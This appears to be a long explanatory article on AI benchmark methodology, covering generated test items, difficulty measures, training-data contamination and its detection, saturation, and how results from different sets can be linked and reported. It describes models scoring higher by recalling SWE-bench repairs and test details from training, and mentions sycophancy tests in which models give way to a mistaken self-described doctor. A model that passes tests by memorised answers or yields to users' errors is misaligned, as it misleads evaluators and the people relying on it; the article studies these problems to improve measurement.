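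The team also looked for family bias, an advantage for models on items written by a model from the same company. The average bias was small. In English computer science, GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on items from their own family than on other items, while Claude scored 9.1 points lower on items from its own family. Claude's items were about three points harder for the whole panel, which explains only part of that gap.

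Zheng and colleagues used Kendall's τ (tau) to test whether generated items preserve an established ranking of models. τ is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 to 1. Agreement varied sharply between subjects and languages, so a generated set that ranks models sensibly in one subject is weak evidence that the same designer's set will do so in another.

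Two people also checked 146 of the items, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in five (3.4%). They agreed on whether an item had a fatal flaw 97.3% of the time, mostly because neither saw one, but they disagreed systematically about how ambiguous the items were. This makes it harder to separate hard questions from unclear ones, since even careful readers may draw the line in different places.

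### What people find hard

Makers often want to know how hard an item is before any model tries it, and one guide is how long it takes a skilled person. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR timed people on tasks, mostly in software, that took between a few seconds and many hours. Models at the time almost always succeeded on tasks that took people less than four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that took more than about four hours. The logarithm of the time people took accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success.

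METR's method is close to item response theory. It replaces the estimated difficulty b with the logarithm of the time a human takes on the task, and expresses a model's ability as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. People can understand this scale, and it can be used for items from different sets.

But almost any measure of difficulty looks good when tasks range from seconds to hours, and human time is less help in choosing between two tasks that each take about an hour. Human time also fails as a measure of difficulty across different kinds of work. The best models now solve most of FrontierMath's problems, though these take specialists hours or days. A task can also take a person all afternoon just because it is tedious, like retyping a thousand addresses.

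The gap in accuracy between experts and non-experts is a poor guide to how hard a question is for models. GPQA had a wide gap, but the best models now answer nearly every question in its Diamond subset correctly. Models train on specialist literature in every field, so a question that is hard for non-experts may not be hard for models. The gap is better evidence that a question is sound, because experts would also be marked wrong if the answer key were wrong. Each question in the Diamond subset had to be answered correctly by two independent experts.

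Authors' difficulty ratings predict which problems models will fail, but only for a while. On the original FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4.7 did about half as well on Tier 4, the problems rated hardest, as on the lower tiers. On the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 does equally well on Tier 4 and the lower tiers, so the ratings no longer predict which problems it will fail.

BenchMaker's developers found that models are not reliable judges of difficulty either. *IDGen* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that difficulty for people often differs from difficulty for models, and it uses a separate model, trained on past results, to predict difficulty. Judging discrimination, or how well a question separates strong students from weak ones, is harder still. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), every model did worse than chance at choosing which of two school exercises discriminated better, probably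 because the models picked the harder exercise, which nearly every student may have got wrong.

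## Has the model seen the answers?

An item's difficulty also depends on whether the model saw it in training. A contest problem that takes a specialist all afternoon is easy for a model that memorized the solution. A correct answer gets the same score whether the model worked it out or recalled it, so evaluators need other ways to tell the difference.

### Four kinds of exposure

In the invented problem, a baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30, which leaves 18. The problem could have reached a model in four ways.

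| Kind | What the model meets |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | The problem word for word, perhaps with its answer |
| Paraphrase | "Four trays hold a dozen rolls apiece. After the baker sells 30, how many remain?" |
| Closely related item | "A florist fills 6 vases with 8 roses each and sells 20 roses. How many are left?" |
| Look-up | A web page with the problem and its answer, which the model finds during the test |

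A model that has seen an exact copy or a paraphrase of the baker problem can answer "18" from memory. The florist problem's answer is 28, so remembering it doesn't help with the baker problem, but a model that has seen it has practised the method. Whether that counts as contamination depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure only school arithmetic, the practice does little to undermine it, since anyone learns arithmetic by practising. Practice on thousands of close variants does much more to undermine a score meant to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

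Cheating is easiest to catch when the model looks up answers during the test, because the harness can record every page and file it opens. Evaluators can search those records for the answers, block the pages that contain them and rerun the affected items. Switching off the internet is simpler, but it changes the task if the set is supposed to test research skills. A coding model may also find the answer offline if its copy of the software includes the project's later history, which contains the original repair.

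The other three kinds happen during training, and usually only the developer has a record of what the model trained on.

### How much a leak adds

Suppose a model would get 60% of a set right without any leak. It has seen a fifth of the items, and it answers 95% of those correctly. Its score is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 48% + 19% = 67%.

In general, the score rises by c(r − t), where c is the share of items seen, r is the accuracy on seen items and t is the true accuracy. Here that is 0.2 × 35, or seven points. The formula assumes that the seen items are as hard as the rest.

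The same leak adds only one point for a model with a true accuracy of 90%. If both models have seen the same fifth of the items, the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 24. A leak can therefore make models look both better and more alike than they are.

An evaluator who knows the share of items the model has seen, c, and its accuracy on those items, r, can calculate its true accuracy from the score S with the formula t = (S − cr)/(1 − c). If the score is 67% and r is 95%, the true accuracy is about 64% if the model saw a tenth of the items, 60% if it saw a fifth and 55% if it saw three tenths. The value of r also varies, since a model may learn very little from a single copy of an item, as in the experiment that Zhang and Stadie analysed.

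### Searching the training data

A developer can search the training data for the items directly. The usual method is to look for sequences of words that appear both in an item and in a training document. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, give an exact rule, which they used for a small language model designed to run on robots and in cars. They compare sequences of five words and give rare sequences more weight than common ones. Each match gets a score:

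score = 0.75 × question overlap + 0.25 × answer overlap.

An item counts as contaminated if the score is at least 0.8 or the answer overlap is at least 0.5. People inspect borderline cases. If a document contains the whole question and a fifth of the answer, the score is 0.75 + 0.05 = 0.80, just enough to flag the item. A document with the whole question and no answer scores 0.75, so a person decides whether the item counts. The rule would miss the paraphrase about the baker because it shares no five-word sequence with the original.

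To find paraphrases, Yang and colleagues converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A judge model and then a person checked any pair of texts whose similarity was above 0.8. They searched only the fine-tuning data this way, so they would have missed a paraphrase in the 6.2 trillion tokens of earlier training data.

Both searches can also raise false alarms. Two law exams may share a lot of wording because they quote the same statute, yet ask different questions about it. The questions about the baker and the florist have similar meanings but different answers. For this reason, Yang and colleagues do not count questions that are related but written independently.

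They then compared the model's scores with and without the flagged items. Removing those items lowered the score on GSM8K, the school arithmetic set, from 78.6% to 76.9% and raised the score on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, from 45.0% to 47.3%. Scores on the other six sets changed by one point or less. They conclude that contamination had little effect, which is plausible for the copies they found. But the two scores come from different sets of items, and the flagged ones may be easier or harder than the rest. Seeing an exercise in advance is unlikely to make a model worse at it, so the rise on MBPP probably reflects a difference in difficulty.

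### Reading the model's probabilities

Outsiders rarely have the training data, but for many open models they can see the probability the model assigns to each next word. A model usually assigns higher probabilities to text it was trained on, so a membership test uses these probabilities to estimate whether a particular text was in the training data.

One text is weak evidence, because a model can predict a simple sentence well without ever having seen it. A method called LLM Dataset Inference therefore combines the signals from many texts. It uses a statistical test to check whether the suspect set looks more familiar to the model than a second set that the model has certainly not seen. This works only if the two sets are alike in every other way. If the suspect questions are shorter or simpler, they will look more familiar for that reason alone.

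Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried this method and two others on 25 models. The methods were correct in 201 (60%) of the 335 tests for which the right answer was known. Dataset Inference did well when the held-out text was very similar to the training text, with 28 of 32 correct on samples from a large training collection. But it wrongly reported that all three sizes of the model OLMo 2 had trained on the training portions of MMLU and DROP, a reading comprehension set. The comparison texts for those tests came from the test portions, which may differ from the training portions in style or difficulty.

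The second method generates its own comparison texts, so it doesn't need an unseen set. With only 2,000 texts to learn from, the generator produced poor imitations, and the method was right in 12 of 32 cases. With nearly all the available data, the method was right in 23 of them, but few evaluation sets are that large.

The third method, CoDeC, shows the model another item from the same set before the test item. An example usually raises a model's confidence on unfamiliar material, so if confidence falls, the model may have trained on the set. On the large training collection, CoDeC flagged all 16 samples that the models had trained on, but also all 16 that they had not. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using it only to compare models on the same set.

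Another test checks whether a model gives a higher probability to the items in their published order than in other orders. The tester joins the items in their published order, records the probability the model gives to the whole text, and repeats this with the items shuffled. If the items have no natural order and the model wasn't trained on the published file, the published order would rank ahead of 99 random shuffles only one time in 100. A false alarm is likely if the items go from easy to hard, or if one question refers to the one before it. The test will miss a leak if the developer shuffled the items before training, or if the items appeared in the training data one at a time on different web pages.

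When any of these tests finds nothing, the set may be clean or the test may be too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for telling these apart. The smallest share of seen items that a test will usually detect is about

2.486/(e√m),

where m is the number of items and e is the strength of the signal. To find e, the tester takes the difference between the average signal for seen and unseen items and divides it by the standard deviation for unseen items. "Usually" here means four times in five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

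Suppose seen items score a quarter of a standard deviation higher (e = 0.25). With 500 items, the smallest detectable share is about 44%, so the leak in the worked estimate, a fifth of the items, would normally go unnoticed even though it adds seven points. Detecting it would take about 2,500 items. These figures are only a rough guide. When Shihab and colleagues tried the formula's recommended sample sizes, those sizes failed in all nine cases that had passed the validity checks. The samples were small, and the formula relies on an approximation that works best for large ones.

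In a test with a small model trained on known items, exact copies left the strongest signal, followed by paraphrases and then copies with the words in a different order. Training on answers alone left no reliable signal.

### Working from the answers alone

Many commercial models return only text. Janicki and Kanoulas (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, compared membership tests that need only this text, including their own new one. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, each test identified the training text about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

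Testers can also check for recall by giving the model the first part of a problem and seeing whether it produces the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) reports an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, word for word from the first 60% of the text. It could complete almost none of the problems published after its training. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in its training data.

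But some endings are easy to guess. Anand ran the test on seven other models with 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Given the first 80% of a problem, the models completed it exactly in 8.6% of cases. For the 2026 problems, which are newer than all seven models, they did so in 6.2% of cases. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left after the first 80% of the text. Given 60% or less, the models completed none of the problems exactly.

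Testers often count near matches too, which makes short endings easier to complete by guessing. By that standard, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems with at most eight words left to fill in, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25. To separate memory from guessing, Anand counted only the problems that models from other families could not complete. This cut the overall rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4%. The rate for every model outside the Qwen2.5 family fell to 1.6% or less.

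The test can also miss contamination. DeepSeek built one of the seven models by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further, and this model could recall almost nothing that models from other families couldn't guess. Anand suggests that the extra training may have erased the exact wording but kept some of the benefit. The results are consistent with this but do not prove it.

For multiple-choice sets, testers can hide one of the wrong options and have the model supply it. A wrong option is usually harder to work out than the right one, so an exact match suggests that the model has memorized the question. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes work from 2024 in which GPT-4 and Claude filled in missing parts of real test questions with unusual accuracy. This test also gives false alarms when the hidden text is predictable. In the invented gas question, where the options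 are that the pressure halves, stays the same, doubles or quadruples, a model could guess a hidden "quadruples" from the pattern. The test misses a model that learned the question and its answer from a page without the other options.

Testers can also write a twin set, with new items as close as possible to the old ones in style and difficulty. A model that does much worse on the twin was probably trained on the original. The best-known example is GSM1k, which researchers at Scale AI wrote in 2024 to match GSM8K. Some families of models scored several points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. Templates such as those in GSM-Symbolic now produce twins automatically, and ConStat compares a model's results with those of reference models on other sets.

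If a twin's items are harder than the original's, models will score lower on it even if they never saw the original. Its makers should therefore also test it on people, or on models older than the original set. Sampling error can hide a small effect. With 1,000 items in each set and scores near 80%, the gap between the scores has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points.

### What three models remembered about SWE-bench

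In February 2026 OpenAI tested whether models had seen SWE-bench Verified, its set of software repair tasks, by checking what they could recall of it. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, with up to 15 turns to try different approaches. Because GPT-5 had access to the original repair and might have revealed it, another model checked the strongest cases of apparent recall for leaks. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

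All three models remembered some tasks. Given a task's identification number, Gemini gave the old and new versions of the rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. Claude named the file and function in another task and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 saw part of a description saying that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It wrote the exact line that the programmers had added, which also covers a missing password, though the description doesn't mention that case.

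These examples are good evidence that the models had trained on the repairs, but not necessarily on SWE-bench. Every later version of the software includes the repairs, and many model developers train on this public code. Gemini's response to a task number alone is better evidence that it had seen SWE-bench itself.

Recall also doesn't prove that a score is too high, because a model may remember a repair it could have written anyway, such as a simple check for a missing username. To measure any inflation, OpenAI would need to compare the model's success on tasks it remembers with its success on equally hard tasks it doesn't. OpenAI published examples of recall but no such comparison.

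Stronger evidence comes from 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require an option called `edit_only`, which the instructions do not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the option had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. If memory explained all 31 successes, it would account for 6.2 points of the model's score. The total effect could be larger, because memory may also have helped with ordinary tasks.

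OpenAI ran the same probe on SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases. No model could reproduce a complete repair.

### Learning the type of question

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied semantic duplicates. They call a training text a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even if the wording is completely different. For example, MBPP has an exercise on flattening a nested list, and the training data contains a different program that does the same job. Semantic duplicates are harder to deal with than copies, because almost any large collection of text contains some.

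They could search for such texts because the developers of the model Olmo 3 publish its training data. The team took all the data from the later stages of training and a random 1% of the rest, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each item, a program picked the 100 texts with the closest embeddings from each of five datasets. One judge model checked these texts for duplicates of the item, and a stronger one rechecked any it found.

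Every MBPP exercise had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The 76% figure may be too high. With 500 candidates per problem, a judge that wrongly accepted just 0.2% of them would find at least one false match for about 63% of problems, if its errors were independent. A safer minimum is 28%, the share of CodeForces problems whose closest match was a duplicate. But the team searched only a small part of the early training data and would have missed any duplicates in the rest.

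Standard filters remove few of these texts. The team rebuilt several filters, including those that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo developers have described. Together, they removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. Exact copies also got through. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, was in Olmo 3's training data, an error that Olmo's developers have since corrected.

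To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three sets in half. The third set, MuSR, consists of mystery stories that take several steps of reasoning to solve. They trained Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of one half of each set and tested it on both halves. The control is a related set on which scores should improve only if the model has learned something more general.

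| | MuSR | MBPP | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 46% | 37% |
| Exact copies: same half | 88% | 63% | 48% |
| Exact copies: other half | 87% | 49% | 43% |
| Semantic duplicates: same half | 86–88% | 55% | 28–39% |
| Semantic duplicates: other half | 86–88% | 54% | 28–37% |
| Control before training | 28% | 55% | 50% |
| Control after semantic duplicates | 28–30% | 67% | 49–51% |

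On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on stories it had never seen in any form. Training on texts whose embeddings were close to those of the MuSR stories barely changed the score. The team calls this pattern shallow generalization, because the improvement extends to the rest of the set but not to related sets. But Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the MuSR control, so a real improvement might not have shown up there. The MBPP control score rose by 12 points, so the model had probably learned some programming. Training on semantic duplicates raised the ZebraLogic score little or not at all, and that result is hard to interpret because the model had already trained on many of the puzzles.

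The team also tested a more realistic proportion of duplicates. In the MBPP search, about 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicated any given exercise, so the team replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR stories. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 stories than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the clean version got worse during training.

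The rate for each story is realistic, but the total exposure may not be, because five percent of the training examples were about a single evaluation set and MuSR has no known duplicates in Olmo 3's data. The study shows that this kind of exposure can inflate a score by about ten points, but not that it has inflated any published MuSR result.

Twin sets have a serious weakness. A model trained on duplicates of half of MuSR did equally well on the other half, so it would probably do well on a twin too. GSM1k could reveal that a model had memorised particular problems, but a model that had practised on thousands of similar ones might score as well on GSM1k as on the original set. A related set in a different style is a better check, provided the model scores well above chance on it.

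### Do secret sets last longer?

If leaks are what wears evaluation sets out, secret sets should stay useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues tested this in a study published at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They collected the top five scores on each of 60 text-based sets and calculated

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE and saturation = exp(−R²),

where s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of the difference. The result is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. Of the 60 sets, 29 scored at least 0.7, which the team counts as high saturation. Public and private sets did not differ significantly, and the team concludes that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation.

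The comparison is very weak, because only four of the 60 sets were private. Overall, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated. At that rate, even a result in which none of the four private sets was highly saturated would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The study also measured each set's saturation at only one time, so it cannot establish that private sets saturate as fast as public ones.

The count of 29 also depends on a choice in the formula. The team used the square root of the number of items, instead of the number itself, to stop very large sets from dominating. On MATH-500, where the top five scores ran from 99.2% down to 98.2%, this gives a standard error of 3.4 points and a saturation of 0.92. With the full 500 items, the error would be 0.7 points and the saturation 0.14. The team found that using the full count hardly changes how the sets rank by saturation, but fewer than one set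 in five stays in the same category.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The result for size partly follows from the formula, which gives larger sets a smaller error. Age may matter because an older set has had more time to leak, or because it is used to test models much more capable than those it was written for. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually tune their models to familiar sets, but acknowledge that their data cannot identify the cause.

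Saturation is also the wrong measure of whether secrecy works, because a secret set is meant to make high scores believable, and it can do that even when every leading model scores high. If five models score 95% on private items, the set no longer separates them, but a buyer has good reason to think they can do the work. The same scores on a public set might come from memory.

Individual sets suggest that growing ability is often enough to saturate a set. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions, had a saturation of 0.99 even though the top models scored only about 79%. FrontierMath keeps nearly all its problems private, yet the best models went from solving almost none of them in late 2024 to solving most of them in 2026. One of those models comes from Anthropic, which does not have OpenAI's access to the problems. Anthropic could have kept questions that Epoch AI sent to its servers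 in earlier tests, but greater mathematical ability is a much more likely explanation for most of the rise. Leakage probably matters more for SWE-bench Verified, where only a few points separated the best models and memorization may have accounted for six points.

Makers could separate the two causes by publishing a random half of a new set and keeping the other half secret. Suppose the best score on both halves starts at 50%, and two years later it is 90% on the public half and 84% on the secret half. Publication would then account for about six points of the rise on the public half, and the other 34 would have happened anyway. Some of those 34 points might not reflect general ability, because if developers had trained on closely related problems, both halves would have become easier, as both halves of MuSR did.

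## Can results from separately made sets be compared?

When a maker splits one set at random into a public half and a secret half, scores on the two halves are comparable because chance alone decided which items went where. Sets written by different authors aren't matched in this way. Suppose two companies each write 300 conversations in which a self-described doctor makes a mistake, and each tests its own model on its own set. The first company's model gives way in 15% of conversations and the second's in 30%. The standard error of the gap is about 3.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The second model may be easier to sway, but it's also possible that the second company's imaginary doctors were more persuasive or that its harness gave them more turns to insist.

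If every researcher makes a different test, a gap between two results can come from the models, the items or the settings. Writing more items doesn't help to tell these apart. Running both models on both sets with the same settings does, as in this invented outcome:

| | First company's set | Second company's set |
|---|---|---|
| First company's model | 15% | 20% |
| Second company's model | 25% | 30% |

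Ten of the 15 points come from the models and five from the items.

### Rankings and scores

The two companies' sets rank the two models in the same order but give different rates for how often each one gives way. This is common, because harder items lower every model's score. Under item response theory, with a discrimination of 1, three models of ability 0, 1 and 2 score 50%, 73% and 88% on a set where every item has difficulty 0. If every item has difficulty 2, they score 12%, 27% and 50%. The order is the same, but the best model's score on the hard set equals the worst model's score on the easy one. Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath similarly raised every model's score and left the ranking much the same.

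A developer choosing between two versions of a model may only need to know which one scores higher. A hospital that can tolerate errors in 2% of cases needs the score itself, since the best of ten models may still be too unreliable to use. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo describes policy researchers who complain that a benchmark score shows almost nothing about whether a model is fit for a real setting, and machine-learning researchers who reply that benchmarks have driven a decade of progress. Koyejo thinks both groups are right, because they are talking about different uses of the same score.

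### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, thinks rankings are the main thing benchmarks offer. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an October interview in Quanta Magazine, sums up his view of today's benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". He also calls them "the mistake that made machine learning".

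In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt reports that model rankings carried over between many test sets, but accuracy figures did not, even between similar sets. Under statistical theory, a test set should be locked away. Researchers instead put theirs online and competed on them for years, which should have made the scores meaningless, yet the rankings held up. Models that did better on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, also did better on the much larger ImageNet, and the ImageNet ranking carried over to many other sets. Researchers then built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web data that resembled ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order.

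Those experiments compared model designs trained on the same data. Language models are trained on different data, most of it unknown to evaluators, so a worse model may score higher on a particular test just because its training data prepared it better for that test.

Hardt also points to a problem with suites that combine many tasks into one ranking. Suppose a suite orders models by their average rank over five tasks. Model X beats model Y on three tasks and loses on two, so X averages 1.4, Y averages 1.6, and X comes first. Now someone adds a weaker model, W, which comes last on the three tasks that X wins and falls between Y and X on the other two. X's average becomes 1.8, Y's stays at 1.6, and Y comes first, although neither model's answers have changed. Averaging the scores instead of the ranks avoids this, but then tasks with widely spread scores have more influence on the order.

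In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) ranked 61 open models on each of 24 older sets and compared the rankings for every pair of sets. Kendall's τ averaged 0.51, so two sets put about three-quarters of model pairs in the same order on average. Agreement was little better between sets on the same subject, with a τ of 0.56 for GSM8K and MathQA, which both test mathematics.

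They then trained each model on practice items from a set before testing it on that set, which took 1,464 training runs. The average τ rose to 0.74, meaning that about 87% of model pairs were in the same order, and τ for the two mathematics sets rose to 0.82. This is good evidence that unequal preparation caused much of the disagreement. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a later method that also brought the GSM8K and MathQA rankings closer together, without practice items.

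Some people prefer to leave the disagreement alone, because models have different strengths and a user can look at the set nearest to the job. Zhang and colleagues reply that this is poor advice when two sets for the same job disagree. But equal training shows which model would be best after some practice, while a buyer usually wants to know how the model works as sold. All the models in the experiment had at most 14 billion parameters, and the smallest were tiny, so the results provide little evidence about two leading models of similar ability. The method also doesn't suit tests of behaviour, because training both companies' models on conversations with mistaken doctors would teach them to stop giving way.

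### Same items, different settings

Two laboratories can get different results even from the same items. Biderman and colleagues tested models from 2022 and 2023 on ARC, a set of science questions, using two common formats. In one, the model is given only the question, and the testing program takes the answer text to which the model assigns the highest probability. In the other, the model is given lettered options and picks a letter. Switching from the first format to the second raised Mistral-7B's score from 50% to 72% and lowered Falcon-7B's from 40% to 26%, which is about chance. They also cite a comparison in which three programs for running MMLU produced widely different scores and even different rankings.

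Current models handle lettered options easily, but they are run with more settings that can differ. One is the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the scaffold has a huge effect on tests of agents, especially for weaker models. It also reports that the largest source of errors was faults at the companies that host models and sell access to them.

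*Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union), advises evaluators to grade all models in the same way but to choose prompts according to the purpose of the comparison. They should keep the prompt fixed if they want to know which model works best with a company's existing prompt. If they want to know what each model is capable of, they should look for the prompt that suits it, and record each change, the reason for it and its effect.

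### How much of a gap is chance?

Even with identical settings, a small set gives an uncertain score. The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the fraction of items answered correctly and n is the number of items. If a model gets half of 100 items right, the standard error is 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 40% to 60%. Halving the width of that interval takes 400 items.

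Suppose another model gets 60%. If the two models took different samples of 100 items from the same pool, the standard error of the gap is 7 points, and the interval runs from −4 to 24. The better score could easily be luck. If they took the same 100 items, the standard error is

√((x + y − (x − y)²)/n),

where x and y are the shares of items that only one of the two models got right. If one model alone was right on 14 items and the other alone on 4, this gives 4.1 points and an interval from about 2 to 18. The scores are the same as before, but now there is fairly good evidence of a difference. Researchers who share a set lose this advantage if they publish only the totals, because nobody else can then work out x and y.

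### These items or items like them

A model's score also varies from run to run. Repeating the test measures that variation, but not how the score would change with other items. Keller and colleagues built NIST's report AI 800-3 (February 2026) around this difference. They define benchmark accuracy as how well a model does on the exact items in a set, and generalized accuracy as how well it would do on the wider class of similar items.

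Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on half the items in a class and a 10% chance on the other half, so its average accuracy is 50%. The variance between items is 0.16, and the variance between runs on one item is 0.09. With n items and k runs of each, the standard error is √(0.09/(nk)) for benchmark accuracy and √(0.16/n + 0.09/(nk)) for generalized accuracy.

| Test | Error for these items | Error for the wider class |
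|---|---|---|
| 100 items, one run | 3.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 100 items, ten runs | 0.9 points | 4.1 points |
| 1,000 items, one run | 0.9 points | 1.6 points |

Running the same 100 items ten times takes about as much computing time as running 1,000 different items once, but the additional items give much better support for a claim about the wider class. This favours generated sets, in which an extra item may cost half a cent, as long as the items are sound.

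NIST tried its methods on 22 leading models and three sets: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, explains that the usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond but not on questions of that kind in general. NIST also fitted a generalized linear mixed model, which is related to item response theory. This narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy further but required more assumptions about the data.

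The same method separates variation between questions from variation between repeated runs of the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. In the first task, which has word problems about small tables, results varied more between questions but less between runs. In the second, which asks whether an argument is valid, repeated runs of the same question disagreed more often. An evaluator would gain relatively more from adding questions to the first task and from adding runs to the second.

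None of these formulas accounts for differences between sets written by different authors. Generalized accuracy means accuracy on items like those in the set, and two companies that write items about mistaken doctors may have different kinds of conversation in mind.

### Linking two sets

Exam boards have the same difficulty when they write a new paper every year. They often include some questions from an earlier paper, called anchor items, and use them to work out how much harder the new paper is. Suppose two laboratories each make a set of 300 items and agree to share 100 of them. Each tests one model:

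| | 100 anchor items | 200 other items | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, first set | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Model B, second set | 80% | 55% | 63% |

Model A has the higher total, but Model B did better on the items both took. Converting each share of correct answers, p, to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), puts the other items on the same scale. In item response theory with a discrimination of 1, the log-odds equal the model's ability minus the item's difficulty, so differences can be added and subtracted.

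1. On the anchors, A has log-odds of 0.85 and B has 1.39.
2. On the other items in the second set, B has 0.20. Those items are therefore harder than the anchors by 1.39 − 0.20 = 1.19.
3. On those items A would have 0.85 − 1.19 = −0.34, which is 42%. Its total on the second set would be about 51%, against B's 63%.
4. The other items in the first set were as hard for A as the anchors, so B would probably get about 80% on the first set, against A's 70%.

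Model B comes out ahead on both sets, but this conclusion depends entirely on the anchors. If B alone answered 15 of them correctly and A alone answered 5, the ten-point gap has a standard error of 4.4 points. With only 20 anchors and the same rates, the standard error would be 9.7 points, and the link would be nearly useless. The anchors also have to represent both sets, and both laboratories have to grade them the same way. If B had trained on the anchors, it would look more able than it is, and the second set would look harder than it is.

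Laboratories that want to keep all their items secret can instead each run the same few reference models on their own sets. If a reference model gets 50% on the first set and 35% on the second, the second is harder by about 0.62 in log-odds, and B's 63% there corresponds to roughly 76% on the first. One reference model is too few, because it may be weak at something that only the second set covers. Several open models of different strengths are better, since anyone can keep a copy of the same version, while a company may change or withdraw a model that it hosts. LiveBench's makers already rerun 40 to 50 models at each update, so they have the results needed for this kind of comparison.

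Researchers can put many sets and models on a joint scale if enough of their results overlap. Each model gets one ability score, and each set gets a difficulty and a discrimination, as if the whole set were a single item. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is one such scale. Two models can have comparable ability scores even if they were never tested on the same set, as long as results from other models link the sets they were tested on.

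A joint scale assumes that one ability explains most of the results. The evidence for this is mixed. In the 24 sets that Zhang and colleagues studied, a single factor explained 69% of the variation in scores, or 85% after equal training, and it closely followed the amount of computing used to train each model. But *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which used results from 102 models on six sets, found that one scale for all six worked less well than a separate scale for each. A joint scale is therefore reasonable for following general progress over the years but much less useful for choosing a model for mortgage questions. It shouldn't include sycophancy, because more capable models aren't necessarily less sycophantic.

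### What evaluators need to publish

Linking works only if people know exactly what each laboratory ran. For a generated set, that takes more than the name of the test:

| To publish | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Version of the set | Corrections can change every score |
| Description of the behaviour, example items and random seed | They determine which items the generator writes |
| Exact versions of the generator, simulated user and judge | Bloom's results depended on all of these roles |
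| Prompts for each of those models and for the model under test | Small changes in wording can change scores |
| Harness settings, such as tools, turns, time limits and attempts | They can make the same item easier or harder |
| Rejected items, with reasons | A filter can put one model at a disadvantage |
| The mark for every item in every run | Others need it for paired comparisons and for finding faulty items |
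| The rule for combining marks | Averaging MMLU by subject instead of by question moves scores by several points |

A random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, doesn't guarantee the same items, because a hosted model can respond differently to the same request and its owner may retire it. So researchers should keep the finished items as well as the recipe. They can then rerun the saved items to check the original result, and generate a fresh batch from the recipe to see how much that result depends on the particular items. The second check is hard to do for a set that took experts a year to write.

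The US government has begun to write guidance on such reports. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. Its guidance is voluntary and covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The International Network's guidance from July still cited the draft, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The final version may have a different number, since NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), announced in November, belongs to a new series.

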